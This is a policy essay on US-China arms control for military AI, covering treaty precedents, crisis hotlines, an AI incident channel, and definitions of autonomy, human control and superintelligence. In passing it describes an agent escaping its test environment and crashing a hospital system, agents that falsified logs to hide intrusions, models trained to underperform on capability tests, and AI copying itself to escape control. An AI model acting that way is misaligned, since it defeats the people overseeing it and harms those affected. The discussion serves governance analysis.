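AI software is easy to copy. Soviet spies stole American bomb designs, but Soviet engineers still needed plutonium and the factories to make it, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who see chips as a rough equivalent of uranium but acknowledge that the release of trained weights has no nuclear parallel. Lamberth and Scharre cite Meta's language model LLaMA, which leaked onto the message board 4chan despite Meta's attempts to restrict it. No inspector could be sure of having found every copy of a forbidden model, so a treaty has to apply before or during training. The Washington treaty, by contrast, could require countries to scrap existing battleships.

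Dual use is a less novel problem. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to a hypothetical nineteenth-century treaty declaring "No industrialization", but point out that states did regulate particular industrial weapons. Some of those rules were too specific. Governments banned gas-filled projectiles before the First World War, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. The later ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem by forbidding weapons designed to blind people permanently, whatever their technical characteristics, and it has held so far. A ban on certain purposes might work for military AI too, although a laser designed to blind is easier to recognise than software designed to pick targets without a human.

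Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. Arms treaties have affected private industry before. Private shipyards built many of the battleships that the Washington treaty scrapped, and private chemical companies accept international inspectors. But a shipyard's only customer for battleships was the government, which could cancel the order, while AI companies sell to many customers and have investors who expect growth. Governments would be asking AI companies to give up their main business, which is much more than the chemical industry had to accept.

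The hardest problem is how fast AI advances. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing power needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months, according to Lamberth and Scharre. If that rate applied to the models a treaty was meant to stop, they would need only about a tenth as much computing power after two and a half years, the time it took to negotiate SALT I, and less than one two-hundredth after six years, the time it took to negotiate the INF Treaty. The rate for today's models may be quite different, but a cap on computing power that took years to negotiate would be out of date by the time it was signed unless someone had the authority to lower it.

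*How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence* (Maas, 2019) was nevertheless fairly optimistic about controlling military AI. Maas took three lessons from nuclear history. First, shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon. Second, organised communities of experts can bring about arms control. Third, complex systems have "normal accidents", failures that arise from how their parts interact and that good operators cannot always prevent. Maas concluded that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate for many military uses of AI. The third lesson counts against relying on the sort of promise that Bessent described after Shenzhen, because a human can be involved in a decision without understanding what the system is about to do.

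In their 2022 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, and its 2023 successor, Scharre and Lamberth thought a ban on all military AI unworkable but expected that states might limit particular uses if the rules were clear and compliance could be verified. Research since then has concentrated more on computing power, which is easier to find than software. Baker's "qualified optimism" extends only to AI that needs very large amounts of computing power, so his research doesn't help much with a targeting program that runs on a drone. He did most of that research as a contractor for OpenAI.

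*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues for agreements on military AI but acknowledges general objections to arms control. Critics have argued that arms control compromises security, cannot overcome conflicting interests, and can even make war more likely by disturbing a balance of power. The last objection has some force for drones in the Taiwan Strait, where a limit might weaken the side trying to deter an attack.

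Hatz defends the nuclear analogy on different grounds. She argues that it gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies to avoid and makes ambitious proposals respectable, none of which requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not show that an AI treaty would work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence, cite precedents to show that governments can adopt a measure and argue separately that it would be effective.

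Older treaties offer little help on how an AI limit should end. Finke surveyed eight agreements and treaty systems, including the ABM Treaty and the NPT, and found that none specifies when its purpose has been achieved. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave. That was acceptable for biological weapons because nobody hoped to build them safely one day. Many supporters of an AI limit do hope that the restricted systems can eventually be built safely, so they would need a test for when to lift the limit. Finke recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation develops that test, with any country that wants to leave early giving four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre to date. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, which would be long enough for a country to build several such data centres.

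## What do earlier hotlines and rules of military conduct teach?

Rivals can agree on how their forces behave and how their leaders reach each other without limiting any weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union did this fairly well during the Cold War. The United States and China have signed similar agreements since 1998, but China has repeatedly refused to take calls during crises, and its pilots kept flying dangerously close to American aircraft. The AI incident channel would be another such agreement, and it would probably fail in similar ways unless its designers address the causes.

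### The Soviet record

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963. They chose a teletype because written messages are harder to mistranslate than speech, and operators at both ends tested it every hour.

Washington and Moscow first made serious use of their hotline in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and an American carrier launched aircraft towards it. Moscow could have mistaken them for an attack on Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to explain what the aircraft were doing, and the Soviet premier, Kosygin, replied that he had passed the message to Cairo. Johnson's message was easy to believe because Soviet ships nearby could see where the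 aircraft went. But leaders can also lie over a hotline. When Carter protested against the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, even though those troops had just killed the Afghan president.

A US-Soviet agreement of September 1971 requires each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons and could create a risk of nuclear war. It must also do so if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects that could create such a risk. The agreement has little record of use in emergencies. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. Moscow appears to have learned of the false alarm from the press, and Brezhnev wrote to Carter to complain.

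The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more frequent danger, that of American and Soviet warships shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The agreement forbids ships to aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at each other as if to attack, or to shine searchlights at another ship's bridge. Aircraft may not simulate attacks on ships or perform stunts over them. Ships must signal what they are about to do, and a ship that shadows another must keep far enough away to avoid a collision. The agreement sets no minimum distances, which Moscow wanted but Washington refused.

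Naval officers ran the agreement. Complaints went through naval attachés, and officers from both navies met once a year to review the cases. By American estimates, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s. Warmer relations may explain part of the early drop, but the meetings continued even when relations were poor, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

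In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange routine notices about arms control agreements. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, describes a secure line that is open day and night and carries short messages in a fixed format. New START alone produced more than 25,000 of them, or about 40 a week. People who exchange that many messages know the format and notice quickly when the line is down.

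### The Chinese record

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 commits the United States and China to meet and discuss safety, but sets no rules for ships or aircraft. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew of 24 for 11 days. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh's preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after both events.

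The two defence ministries have had their own line since 2008, but Karson and Koh report that a call requires 48 hours' notice. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, but Beijing declined, and the Chinese defence ministry later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere. The line is of little use in a crisis if China will "only" talk when it considers the atmosphere good.

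In November 2014 the two countries signed one memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities and another on safe encounters at sea. They added rules for air encounters the next year. None of these commitments is legally binding. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of its aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported a sharp drop after Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, although the rules had not changed.

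The maritime talks have at least survived. China called them off in August 2022, but VOV World reports that officers met again in Honolulu, for the first time since December 2021. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue from these talks that the two governments can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it. They are right, but the talks did not prevent the 2001 collision, and they stopped when the intercepts were at their worst.

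### The promise not to steal trade secrets

The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi on trade secrets is the closest precedent for AI, because it was about hacking. It did not ban ordinary espionage.

Theft did fall, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China, and reported in June 2016 that their intrusions had dropped from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. When the decline began, Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, and the United States had just indicted five Chinese officers for hacking. Washington was also preparing sanctions in the weeks before the agreement. The promise probably prolonged a decline that had other causes. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the drop may reflect hackers becoming more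 careful.

The improvement lasted about two years, and by 2018 the Justice Department was indicting more hackers. The agreement had also created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline for stalled requests. The ministers met three times under Obama. A successor dialogue met once under Trump, in October 2017, and then lapsed. The AI channel could easily lapse in the same way, with no dispute over its terms, if the officials who run it move on and nobody schedules the next meeting.

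### Why did the Soviet versions work better?

A common explanation is that Beijing sees safety rules as a way to make American patrols near its coast safe, and therefore routine. Chinese officials have told American counterparts that such rules are like giving a speeding driver a seat belt. The Soviet navy also patrolled the world's oceans, so its captains wanted the same protection as the Americans. China's navy has long operated mostly near home, where the risk of a collision is one of the few things that might discourage American ships and aircraft.

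This explanation fits the intercepts well. They declined after a summit while the patrols continued, which suggests that Beijing had been using the risk deliberately and could reduce it. A Soviet case also supports the explanation. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters Moscow claimed in the Black Sea. Like Beijing, Moscow had little interest in making an unwelcome visit safe. Washington and Moscow settled the underlying legal question the next year.

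This explanation accounts much less well for China's refusal to take calls. Beijing refused to talk after the embassy bombing, which had nothing to do with patrols, and during the balloon incident, which involved a Chinese aircraft over American territory. Refusing a call is a low-risk way to show anger, and Chinese officials may also be unwilling to say anything before the leadership has decided on a position. Soviet leaders had more reason to answer, since a misunderstanding with the United States could have destroyed their country within an hour.

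An AI channel would avoid part of the seat-belt problem. A runaway American agent in a Chinese network gives Beijing no useful leverage, and it could harm China even if China had deployed no forces. But Beijing could still object that the channel lets American companies be careless and then apologise. It might object less if both sides had something to report. Most of the known cases come from American laboratories, though Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) describes web-browsing agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent that behaved in ways Tencent had not intended. The article also quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who describes Chinese laboratories as "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". If the American government kept sending notices and received none, it would soon lose interest in the channel.

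### What should count as an incident?

The September terms did not define "incident". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* adds that a government might give notice when an autonomous system does something the other side could mistake for an attack.

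Karson and Koh define an incident most precisely, as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model gradually becoming less reliable. Paul Triolo, the technology consultant, suggested a much lower threshold to VOA, which an agent would meet by gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

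The three definitions give different answers when an agent breaks into a hospital's network:

| What the agent does | Triolo | Chan | Karson and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the network and leaves | Notify | No notice | No notice |
| Copies patient records | Notify | Probably no notice | Probably no notice |
| Shuts down one hospital | Notify | Notify | Unclear |
| Shuts down a city's hospitals | Notify | Notify | Notify |

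Copying patient records does no immediate damage, but it looks like espionage, especially if the patients include soldiers or officials. A threshold based on harm would therefore miss some of the events most likely to cause a misunderstanding. Triolo's threshold would cover them but could produce far too many notices.

A better rule would depend on which system the agent entered. Governments could list protected systems and require immediate notice of any unauthorised entry, whether or not it did damage. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed red lines that could supply most of the list. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, they cover nuclear command systems, energy, finance and healthcare. Governments could report break-ins to other systems at a regular meeting.

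Bessent said in his speech of 10 November that each country would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. This is complicated by the fact that most Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and run them. If an American company loses control of an agent built on a Chinese model, Beijing may not know about it. The duty to notify should fall on the country where the operator is based.

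Even a short list could take a while to negotiate. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) thought Triolo's proposal for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too ambitious for the first talks. They preferred regular exchanges among technical experts, perhaps with a commitment to make contact when something urgent happened. Two months later the presidents agreed to more than that, but the governments could still start with notices about hospitals and power grids and negotiate red lines later.

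### An agent in a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that finds weaknesses in software. The agent gets out of its test environment and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, China. It copies some files and, while looking for more, crashes the system that dispenses drugs.

The hospital probably notices first, because the pharmacy stops working. Its technicians see traffic from rented servers, which tells them little about who is behind it or whether it is an AI. The company may notice hours or days later. Its records may not help, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists late detection among the main weaknesses in handling AI incidents.

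Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyber incident to the government within one hour, and other network operators to do so within four. The American government might not learn of an AI incident at all, because no federal law specifically obliges AI companies to report safety incidents, as Lee and Hedlin explain in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Bills that would require such reports have stalled in Congress. Some states have reporting laws, but a state regulator has no direct line to Beijing. For now, the channel would therefore depend on the company's willingness to tell Washington about an embarrassing failure.

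If the company does call, somebody in Washington must decide whether to notify Beijing. This is easy under the rule based on protected systems, because the agent entered a hospital's systems, but lawyers could debate for hours whether the incident meets a national security threshold.

The next problem is who would answer in Beijing. Karson and Koh suggest pairing the State Department with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, on the American side, and the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI, on the Chinese side. The diplomats would provide the connection, and the AI agencies would understand the messages. Bessent runs neither American body, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds no American institution clearly in charge of evaluating models or of diplomacy about their risks. China also divides the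 work among several agencies. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff. Given how Beijing has treated earlier calls, the duty officer there would also need standing permission to acknowledge a notice and answer technical questions without first asking the leadership.

Jiang prefers a military hotline for AI incidents. Karson and Koh want civilians to run it because military channels are especially likely to close in a political dispute, and the record since 1999 mostly supports their view. An incident at a hospital would be a civilian matter anyway. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly, so the civilian staff would need a way to get such reports to them.

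The first message should include what the hospital needs to act: when the agent got in, which servers it is using, whether it is still running and whom to call. It should also describe the event as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. These three descriptions come from BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, which reports on Jiang's proposal. The hospital would also like to know which weakness the agent used, but Washington may hesitate to share this because the same weakness probably exists in American hospitals and Chinese hackers could exploit it. Washington could tell the software's maker first and Beijing once a repair is available. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

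Beijing still has to decide whether to believe the message, a problem the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised in the article quoted by The Straits Times. A government that had ordered the break-in would also call it an accident. An investigation cannot settle the question quickly. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for American intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks.

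The timing of the notice is some evidence of whether an incident was an accident or an attack. Suppose Beijing at first considers the two equally likely. It expects an early warning in half of all accidents but in only one attack out of twenty, since attackers rarely announce themselves. After an early warning, the chance of an attack falls from 50 per cent to about 9. If no warning comes, it rises to about 66 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a danger in opening the channel before American companies have to report incidents. Washington may be silent because it doesn't know about an accident, and Beijing may take that silence as a sign of an attack.

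Evidence that Beijing can check would help more, as it did with the aircraft flying to the *Liberty*. If Washington says that the company will shut the agent down at 04:00, and the traffic stops at 04:00, the message becomes more credible. A correct list of servers that the hospital had not yet found would also make it more credible. A spy agency could still have planned its apology in advance, but a third "accident" at a military hospital would be hard to explain.

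This is why the dialogue Godek and Elmgren propose would include a joint review after each incident. Every year, American and Soviet naval officers could compare their accounts of near-collisions, and each side learned which of the other's explanations it could believe. For the Chengdu case, engineers from both countries would need to see some of the company's logs, which it would be reluctant to share.

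## What would the two sides have to define?

The two governments would have to define "incident", "autonomous weapon", "human control", "major military action" and "superintelligence", because they have not agreed on what any of these terms mean. Each has published a position on autonomous weapons, but the positions describe different weapons, and a ban on China's terms would stop almost nothing that either side plans to build. Neither has published a definition of "major military action".

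### Autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. When the directive came out, Breaking Defense reported an assurance that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

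The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't specify what level is appropriate for which weapon. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. A system that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship or base is exempt from this review if an operator supervises it. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines or anything that isn't a weapon system.

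On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, and no revised text appears to be public. Chinese negotiators would therefore be discussing a definition that the Pentagon could rewrite every year.

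China set out its position in a 2022 working paper for UN talks. A research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing reproduces the main passages in a glossary, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). An "unacceptable" autonomous weapon has at least five traits:

- **Lethality.** It carries enough force to kill.
- **Full autonomy.** No human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission.
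- **Irreversibility.** Nobody can stop it once it is active.
- **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and extends its own functions beyond what people predicted.

China would ban "unacceptable" weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones, which stay under human control and let people intervene at any time. Since a weapon needs all five traits to be unacceptable, the ban would cover very little. Few armed forces would want a weapon that might attack their own troops and couldn't be switched off, and the law of war already forbids attacks that don't distinguish between soldiers and civilians.

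A drone might circle over a battlefield, recognise armoured vehicles and attack them without human authorisation, while its operator could still call it off by radio. Under the American directive, this drone is an autonomous weapon and needs senior approval. The Chinese definition does not put it in the unacceptable class, because the operator can stop it. Even a weapon with the other four traits of that class would escape the ban if it had a working off-switch.

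If the enemy jams the radio, the drone fits neither category. It still has an off-switch, so it is not clearly irreversible, but people can no longer intervene at any time, so it is not acceptable either. The case is realistic because jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomous drones over the Taiwan Strait. A usable definition would have to settle whether the switch must work under jamming, and whether a timer that ends the mission would do instead.

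### What counts as human control?

People can control a weapon by approving each strike, by supervising it with the power to veto strikes, or by setting the targets, area and time in advance and then letting it operate on its own. "Human in the loop" usually means the first, but Pentagon officials use the phrase more loosely. One told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive defines autonomous weapons as those that can attack without further human input, so being in the loop may mean only having switched the weapon on. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse the American categories, such as semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons.

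The directive leaves room for all three kinds of control. It requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for more input. China's official standard for acceptable weapons is that people can intervene at any time, which amounts to supervision with a veto. The Tsinghua experts are stricter, taking "meaningful human control" to mean that humans confirm the decision at critical points, including just before a strike. They add that the phrase isn't an official military term, so Beijing would not have to accept their reading.

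American practice may be moving the other way. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and states that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which leaves open which decisions count as critical.

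Even if a human must approve each strike, that person may have little basis for judging it. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and little to go on except the machine's classification. They fired and killed both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had neglected false alarms.

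Decision-support systems could make this routine. In an invented example, a system recommends 200 targets a day and gets 10 of them wrong. Officers who spend ten minutes on each target catch eight of the mistakes, while an officer who spends 20 seconds on each catches one. A human has approved every strike in both cases, but two wrong strikes go ahead in the first and nine in the second. The slower review takes more than 33 hours of work a day, which requires five officers on eight-hour shifts, while one officer can do the faster review in a little over an hour.

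If the system also offers only one recommendation, the officer has nothing to compare it with, and rejecting it means taking personal responsibility for letting a possible enemy go. Both armed forces are buying this software partly for its speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA wants AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and in the new American doctrine AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations". A commander who gave officers ten minutes per target would lose much of that advantage.

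American experts' definition of meaningful human control in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) deals with part of this problem. It requires informed, conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. An agreement could make this more concrete by requiring a minimum time for non-urgent decisions, access to the underlying images or signals, and a record of how often officers reject recommendations. A rejection rate close to zero would mean either that the recommendations are extremely good or that officers are not checking them.

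Directive 3000.09 may not cover software that only recommends targets, because such software may not count as a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would put the software under the same rules as the weapon that carries out the strike. China's working paper also considers the whole chain, but uses it to argue against broad bans, on the grounds that autonomy in only some steps need not lead to indiscriminate attacks.

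### What makes a military action "major"?

The two sides would also have to define "major". According to Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding in The Straits Times, no "major military operation" should be launched without a human. An operation could be major because of the forces involved, the harm it does or the risk that the other side retaliates. These tests often give different results, and the existing definitions do not specify which one to use.

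| Case | Does Directive 3000.09 apply? | "Unacceptable" to China? | A "major" action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence battery | Yes, often without senior review | No, if its crew can switch it off | Not by size, but perhaps by its consequences |
| Drone swarm | Yes | No, if someone can recall it | As a whole, yes; strike by strike, probably not |
| Cyber operation against a power grid | No | Probably not | By harm, yes; by forces involved, no |
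| Nuclear warning system | No, if it only warns | No | No, because it attacks nothing |

The missile-defence battery shows why size is a poor test. Shooting down one missile is a small defensive act that may have to happen faster than a person can think. But the battery may mistake a crewed Chinese or American aircraft for a missile, and shooting that down could start a war. A sensible rule would let batteries fire automatically at missiles but require a person to approve shots at anything that could be a crewed aircraft. This rule would still have left the Tornado's crew in danger, because the system had classified their aircraft as a missile.

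The word "launched" is the difficulty with the drone swarm. An officer who sends 500 drones across the Taiwan Strait has launched the operation, so a human has been involved. The drones can then pick all 500 targets themselves without breaking the rule as Bessent put it. If the rule applied to each strike instead, both governments could argue that no single strike was major.

A cyber operation may have no obvious launch. An AI agent could enter a power company's network in peacetime, with an officer's approval, and cut the electricity months later when it detected that fighting had begun. It is also unclear whether the operation would count as military if an intelligence agency ran it.

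A false alarm from the warning system could lead to a decision to use nuclear weapons, even though the system itself launches nothing. Qi Haotian of Peking University, a contributor to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), writes that the strategic problem goes beyond AI "controlling the button", because armed forces are embedding AI at many points in larger systems. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control is unrealistic. He proposes breaking the process into steps and identifying the risks at each one. His approach would be more useful than asking whether a warning counts as an action.

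A list of actions would define human control better than an adjective, just as a list would work better for defining AI incidents. The governments could name the actions that always need approval from an identified officer, such as attacks on the other country's territory, crewed ships and aircraft, satellites and nuclear command systems. They could leave out drone attacks on uncrewed boats in open water. Both sides would find this hard to accept, because agreeing on which attacks need approval comes close to discussing war plans.

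### Superintelligence and "super intelligence"

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to Realitatea. Researchers use the term more narrowly, and the two meanings are already causing confusion. VOA quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants to "ban artificial superintelligence", and then reports that Trump opposes anything that would control or stifle "superintelligence". Trump was talking about AI in general, but a reader would think he and Ansari meant the same thing.

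The confusion would matter more in a treaty. The clause "Neither party shall develop super intelligence" would ban spam filters if the term had the White House's meaning, but would ban something developers are still trying to build if it had the researchers' meaning. China's official statements avoid the problem by using the ordinary term, *rengong zhineng* (artificial intelligence). A limit on superintelligence would need a different term, such as *chaoji zhineng*, and the Chinese and English versions would have to define it the same way.

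Even the researchers' definition of superintelligence, AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, is too vague for an inspector to use. It doesn't specify which tasks count, how large the margin must be, or whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert. There are two obvious ways to make it measurable.

Capability tests would directly measure the abilities people fear. But testers need a model that is at least partly trained, and a test could detect superintelligence only after someone had built it. The limit would have to be set well below superintelligence, at a warning sign such as the ability to do AI research without human help. Results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests.

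Training compute is useful because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, but it measures the resources used to train a model, not what the model can do. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, another contributor to Xiao and colleagues, distinguishes two views of how developers might reach artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn and reason across many fields. Many in industry expect to get there by using more computing power, more data and larger models. Others think it requires a better understanding of intelligence itself. Defining superintelligence by compute assumes the first view is right. If the second is right, the definition would cover harmless large models and miss a dangerous one that took much less computing power.

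The parties could also avoid measurement by banning AI *intended* to outperform humans at everything, much as governments banned lasers designed to blind. But a company could describe such a training run as work on a better coding assistant. The most workable definition would probably combine the other two approaches, using compute to decide which models need testing and the tests to decide which are forbidden. The governments could set the exact thresholds later, but they would need to agree early on that they are limiting a stage of development and not "superintelligence" itself.

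### The Track 2 glossaries

American and Chinese experts have already tried to compare definitions. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began a Track 2 dialogue (unofficial talks between experts and former officials) in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Early on, participants found that without shared definitions they could not be sure of each other's views, according to a Brookings transcript (2025).

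The two teams compared definitions rather than trying to write common ones. At a meeting in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including autonomous weapons systems, lethality and human-machine interaction, and set each government's published wording side by side, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Each team published its own glossary that year. In February 2025 they moved on to risks, proposing 20 terms and each defining nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

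None of these definitions is official. Still, the group behind the first Chinese glossary included two professors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels, and it drew on the PLA's dictionary of military terms. The glossary is probably as close to a military view as outsiders will get.

Some of the differences would be easy to miss in translation. For the Americans, a "decision point" is a moment when a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese team found no exact equivalent and instead described a decision-making process that starts when a commander receives an order and works out what his superior intends. If an agreement required human approval "at each decision point", an American officer would look for specific moments that needed approval, while a Chinese officer might think his superior's order had already met the requirement.

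The American glossary defines "intelligent cluster/swarm systems" as robots that coordinate their actions. The Chinese definition starts with a cluster of AI servers under unified control and then describes "swarm intelligence". The American side could therefore take a limit on "intelligent clusters" to cover drones, while the Chinese side could take it to cover data centres.

The entries on targeting differ in a more worrying way. In the Chinese glossary, the AI system performs "target confirmation", which includes confirming that the target is lawful. The American glossary describes a similar check as part of the targeting process but doesn't assign it to a machine. The Chinese entry is also hard to reconcile with the same team's view that humans should verify targets. Negotiators could agree that every target needs "confirmation" without agreeing that a person must be involved.

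"Loss of control" may be the first term to cause trouble, because it was on the agenda for the November talks as described by the Chinese account Yuyuan Tantian. The Brookings glossary uses it for situations where humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the legal scholar Li Qiang finds no established Chinese definition and proposes a broader one that also covers systems that fail to do what people intended, which, read literally, includes ordinary malfunctions. He also lists terrorists learning from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which Americans would usually call misuse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) also finds no definition that governments could act on, and proposes grading loss of control by how severe and persistent the failure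 is.

Li's most useful suggestion is to borrow the distinction between "overall control" and "effective control" from international law. A state has overall control of an armed group if it supports the group and helps to organise or plan its operations. It has effective control of a particular act if it ordered that act. Similarly, an officer who sets a drone's mission in advance has overall control but perhaps not effective control of each strike. Lawyers in both countries already know this distinction, so it might be easier to agree on than "meaningful" control.

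### Must the definitions come first?

States have concluded many treaties without defining the main terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty never defines a nuclear weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention does not list the germs it covers. It bans any type or quantity that has no peaceful justification, so the ban still applies as science advances. Qi similarly argues that China and the United States should support a principle on the use of military AI even if it lacks "complete operational benchmarks".

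Vague terms have also caused serious disputes. The ABM Treaty was unclear about missile defences based on new technology, such as lasers in space. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed it to develop and test them, which started a long argument with Congress as well as Moscow. Precise definitions can cause disputes too. The INF Treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and Russia later complained that American armed drones fitted that description.

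The need for precise definitions depends mainly on whether either side wants to operate close to the limit of what an agreement allows. Nuclear weapons are easy to recognise, and neither government appears to want software to order a nuclear strike, so the Lima pledge can work without a definition of human control. With drones and targeting software, both armed forces want to go as far as the rules allow. An undefined promise about "major" operations would let each of them claim to comply while accusing the other of cheating. A ban on superintelligence needs a definition even more, because companies would have to know whether a training run is legal before they start it.

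Talks can begin before the definitions are ready. The two defence ministries could each write down how their rules apply to the same dozen cases, including a drone that loses contact with its operator, and exchange answers. This would go further than the glossary work because the answers would be official.

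## Do the two sides see the same risks?

American and Chinese experts worry about much the same risks, including terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, automated hacking, and AI that escapes its developers' control. But their governments rank these risks differently and have no common way to measure them. On military AI, most of the public evidence comes from games played by language models, which have little in common with a real command system.

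### China's written warnings

Chinese guidance has covered the risk of losing control of AI since September 2024, when the first AI Safety Governance Framework appeared. The framework did not rule out a future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Version 2.0, a year later, added that this might follow a sudden leap in the AI's intelligence.

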